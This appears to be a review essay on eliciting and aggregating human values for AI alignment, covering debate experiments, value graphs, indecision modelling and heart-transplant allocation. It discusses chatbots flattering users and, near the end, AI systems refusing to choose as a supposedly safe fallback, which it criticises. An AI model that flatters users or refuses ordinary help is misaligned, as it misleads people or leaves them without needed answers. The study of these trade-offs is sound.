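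The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. The value most common among women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. This suggests the method can pick up relevant experience that a vote would dilute.

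The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good test would be to write an equally convincing story for the opposite change and see whether people approve of that too.

Edelman and colleagues see an advantage in how the method filters out slogans to reveal the criteria behind them. But someone who says that abortion is murder may be making a claim about what a fetus is, and a card about supporting a frightened girl omits that claim. Still, participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as anyone else to say that the process captured what they cared about. The method also left about 4% of value conflicts unresolved, which gives the AI system discretion in the cases where people did not agree on a wiser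 value.

### Asking again after an argument

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may answer more accurately if they first hear an argument. In its main example, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so the person chooses Bali. The person only has to follow the argument, without having to think of the passport problem themselves.

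Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, so a biased judge would improve if they were willing to correct the bias and get worse if they enjoyed hearing it confirmed.

The latest experiments with human judges are encouraging for factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the idea. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three short arguments, and chose again.

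Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which reported an earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, also found higher accuracy after debate (70.1%) than after hearing from one adviser (60.0%).

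An accuracy of 57.6% is still low when guessing would give 50%. Confident answers were more likely to be correct. Among judges who had read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% of all answers were correct, but 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence were.

These experiments could measure improvement because one of the statements was true. If a debate raised support for the honest reply about the novel from 41% to 58%, those figures wouldn't show whether people's judgement had improved. Researchers could still check whether the new answers last, and whether they depend on who argues for which side. If people favour honesty or kindness depending on which one the more skilful debater defends, the debate is probably creating their preference rather than revealing it.

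### Talking it over

People could also discuss a question with each other. In one part of Carro and colleagues' study, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining individual judgements without discussion worked better. When the researchers gave confident people's votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

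Discussion may be more useful when people disagree about what a criterion should mean. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a plain average would mix. An item is ambiguous if individual raters are unsure about it, and disputed if raters are sure but disagree. Ambiguous items get more context, while disputed items go to a new group that discusses the disagreement and writes guidelines.

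They tested this on ratings of how similar pairs of words are and how toxic online comments are. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again, so a developer who copies the method should also have people rate some items a second time without the added context or new guidelines.

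Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1% for words and 3.5% for comments. Perhaps some raters who had been unsure now knew enough to take sides. A developer who tracked only agreement would count this as a failure, although the raters may have understood the items better. In a simulation, choosing remedies item by item reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the items that received one, but the improvement across all items was not statistically significant.

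### Letting people decline to choose

A "no preference" option means that someone who is torn doesn't have to pick a side, but the developer still has to interpret that response. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. The other, of 62, could also say "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

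Developers can easily discard coin-flip answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient, but neither method reproduced what people did when they had to choose. The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the forced choices. In the group that could choose a coin flip, that patient's share was 89% with the flips discarded and 77% with them split.

The difference can change which option wins. In an example from the paper, option X beats option Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When people can abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people abstain. If each abstention counts as half a vote for each option, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. But if the other nine people voted the same way both times, the seven who abstained had favoured X by 6 to 1 when they had to choose.

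Whether those six votes should count depends on why people abstained. McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons: the options may seem too similar, both may be bad or both very good, each may be better in some ways, or people may not want to "play god". An abstention is useful evidence for X if the person leans towards X but dislikes the responsibility, but not if they see no difference between the patients.

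A developer could offer separate answers such as "they are equally good", "I am torn" and "it depends", and ask people who choose the last one what it depends on. Their replies would show which details to add to the question. Some people won't know which answer describes them, since indifference and incomparability can feel alike, but even a rough division of the answers would be more informative than a random choice.

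Giving users an extra way to respond can also help when a system learns from behaviour instead of questions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but stay on it out of impulse. A system that maximises time spent will learn to offer them whatever is most tempting. In the model, users can signal that they don't want this content by pressing an otherwise useless button that takes a little effort to press. They then need much less foresight to steer the system towards what they value.

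### Comparing outcomes instead of patients

Most of the organ studies described so far ask people to choose between patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking this confuses means with ends. Someone may favour the younger patient because they expect that choice to save more years of life, and they may be wrong. The researchers instead asked people to compare the overall results of two imaginary allocation systems, then used a computer to work out which decisions would produce the results people wanted.

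Each comparison covered six outcomes, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Comparing outcomes can reveal concerns that don't show up in individual cases, such as the wish for both halves of a city to receive a fair share of kidneys. The screen showed survival rates beside the number of deaths per year, a sensible precaution against framing effects. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

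The method assumes that each person gives every outcome a fixed weight. Suppose there are only two outcomes, years of life and fairness, and their weights add up to 1. One system scores 0.8 for years of life and 0.6 for fairness, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.8. Anyone who prefers the first must give years of life a weight above 0.5, which rules out half of the possible weights. The next question can test whether the weight is above 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is 1/32 wide, or about 0.03.

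With six outcomes, the algorithm uses the same idea to narrow down all the weights together, then switches to a second procedure that guarantees an accurate result if the person answers consistently. The 26 participants needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8.

Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons, and their estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when the 12 answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Fixed weights can't represent every way of deciding, such as the thresholds used by some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys. But when Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the explanations written by 13 participants, the models correctly predicted at most 79.2% of these participants' answers, compared with 82.3% for the fixed weights.

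The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. They tested it in a simulation of American heart transplants from April to December 2019. The table also includes a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Most years of life | Trained policy |
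|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poorer areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
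| Score | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

An ideal policy with information about every future patient and donor would score 0.466. The trained policy achieves 95% of that score, and current policy achieves 66%.

These percentages show that the computer was good at optimizing for the goal it was given, but they can't show that the participants' answers were right, because the score is built from those answers. If all 26 had misunderstood what "years of life gained" meant, the mistake would affect both the trained policy's score and the ideal score. A policy trained on random weights might also achieve 95% of the best score for those weights.

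The simple policy reached 92% without asking anyone any questions. Most of the improvement over current policy comes from giving hearts to the patients who would gain the most years, and the participants' answers added about three percentage points. They also changed who benefits. Compared with the simple policy, the trained one yields about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart but raises the transplant rate for patients from poorer areas by 5.4 points. Whether that is a good trade-off is a value question, on which the participants' answers are evidence of what they wanted.

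But the participants came from academic communities, and the study dropped people who stopped early. A different group, such as patients on the waiting list, might have chosen different weights. Experts also picked the six outcomes, so participants could not give weight to anything else, such as whether it is fair to pass over the person who has waited longest. Some people care about how a system treats each patient as well as about its overall results.

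### One split, five treatments

Even good questions will leave some disagreement, and the developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies about the dull novel, and 58 prefer the flattering reply while 42 prefer the honest one. When they answer again a week later, 30 of the 58 change their minds, but only 6 of the 42 do.

The developer also repeats the comparison with more context. If the friend writes for fun, 80% of raters prefer the flattering reply. If the friend is about to quit a job to write, 85% prefer the honest one. We would expect the original split if about two-thirds of the raters had imagined a friend who writes for fun.

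| Treatment | Friend writes for fun | Friend is about to quit a job |
|---|---|---|
| Average all the answers | Flattering reply | Flattering reply |
| Drop raters who changed their minds | Honest reply | Honest reply |
| Keep the spread of answers | Flattering reply 58% of the time | Flattering reply 58% of the time |
| Condition on context | Flattering reply | Honest reply |
| Defer to people | The user decides | The user decides |

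Averaging makes the flattering reply score ln(58/42), or about 0.32, higher than the honest one. A chatbot trained to maximise the score would learn to flatter in both cases, although raters who know that the friend is about to quit a job overwhelmingly oppose flattery. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that averaging loses information about context and leaves out what people learn over time, capturing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

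Averaging has a clear justification in the heart study. If everyone's weights are on a common scale, the policy with the highest average score also gives the group the most total satisfaction. But to create that scale, the researchers had to give every participant's weights the same overall size, so someone who cared intensely about transplants counted no more than someone who barely cared.

Filtering leaves 36 raters who prefer the honest reply and 28 who prefer the flattering one, which reverses the result. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that a filter of this kind reversed 18.6% of verdicts on whether prompts were harmful. In this example, the filter may favour people who follow a simple rule, such as "never lie", because such a rule is easy to apply the same way twice. Giving confident raters more weight has a similar problem. It worked well in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where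 confident judges were more often correct, but someone's certainty that lying is always wrong is not evidence that they are right.

Distributional reward models are one way to preserve disagreement, because they keep the spread of people's answers. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, argue that an AI system should represent the range of reasonable moral judgements. In their study, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while eight language models of the time did so in 0.2–6.2%. A system that hides this disagreement can make one option look like the only reasonable choice.

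That is a good reason for a system to report the disagreement, but not to decide at random in the same proportions. If a hospital's system gave the kidney to the less popular patient 17% of the time, it would match the spread of human answers, but it would treat patients with identical needs differently for no reason that any respondent gave. In the novel example, a chatbot could tell the user that people are divided instead of flattering the user 58% of the time.

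Conditioning on context is the best first step here because it lets raters apply the distinction they already care about. But it needs new data, and the developer has to guess which context matters. Some disagreement also remains, since 20% of raters would be honest with the hobbyist and 15% would flatter the friend who is about to quit. More details might explain some of these answers, but some people probably rank honesty and kindness differently.

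Deferring to people suits this remaining disagreement, but the developer still has to choose which people. The chatbot could offer both replies, explain what might happen if the friend relies on the praise, and let the user decide. However, the user would find a lie convenient, and the friend, who could lose an income because of it, would have no say.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that an AI system could respond to lasting disagreement by choosing an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or by waiting while people deliberate. They accepted that this would not always work. For example, a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right around an obstacle and has no time to ask anyone. But they thought a safe fallback usually exists for long-term safety, because doing nothing leaves people roughly where they would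 be without a powerful AI system.

Waiting can do harm even when nobody is about to crash. A donated heart won't last while a committee debates who should get it. If the debate is about the allocation rules, the current ones stay in place until it ends. In Zilberstein and colleagues' simulation, those rules gain less than half as many years of life per heart as the trained policy, and this comparison doesn't depend on the participants' weights. The current rules also favour some patients over others, so keeping them is not neutral.

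Refusing to choose can even be the worst option. McElfresh and colleagues mention *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and will kill both if she refuses. Chatbots face much milder versions of this problem. Refusing to answer the painkiller question protects the teenager but leaves the nurse without the dose. The developer has then judged whose needs matter more, even if the chatbot says it is declining to judge.

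Irving and Askell could reply that they never called inaction the best option, only a hopefully safe one. They were concerned with decisions that might be catastrophic, where a delay usually does far less harm than a mistake. This reply is strong when an action would be new and irreversible, but it gets weaker as people come to rely on AI systems. If a hospital has replaced its allocation staff with an AI system, it can't return to its old arrangements when the system does nothing, because they no longer exist.

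The fallback also requires a system to recognise that a question is ambiguous. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models the option of flipping a coin between kidney patients, and most of them almost never used it, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The models began to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

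These figures are close to what random flipping would produce. If a person and a model each flip a coin in 30% of cases, independently of each other, 70% of the model's flips fall where the person made a choice, and the model misses 70% of the person's flips. The models had apparently learned to choose the coin in some cases, but not to predict when people would. However, people chose the coin at broadly similar rates across the pairs, so there may have been little for the models to learn from the patients' details. Some of the ambiguity may come from the person answering, in which case a system would have to know that person, or ask them, to detect it.

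When there is no time to ask, a system can sometimes take a cautious middle course, such as giving the dose on the packet along with a helpline number. If two patients have equally strong claims to one heart, many philosophers would accept a coin flip, which gives each patient the same chance. People can also deliberate before an emergency. A carmaker can ask the public what a car should do if its brakes fail, just as participants in the heart study gave their answers before any particular heart was available. This only works for emergencies that someone has foreseen, and people's answers about an imagined case may differ from what they would want in a real one.
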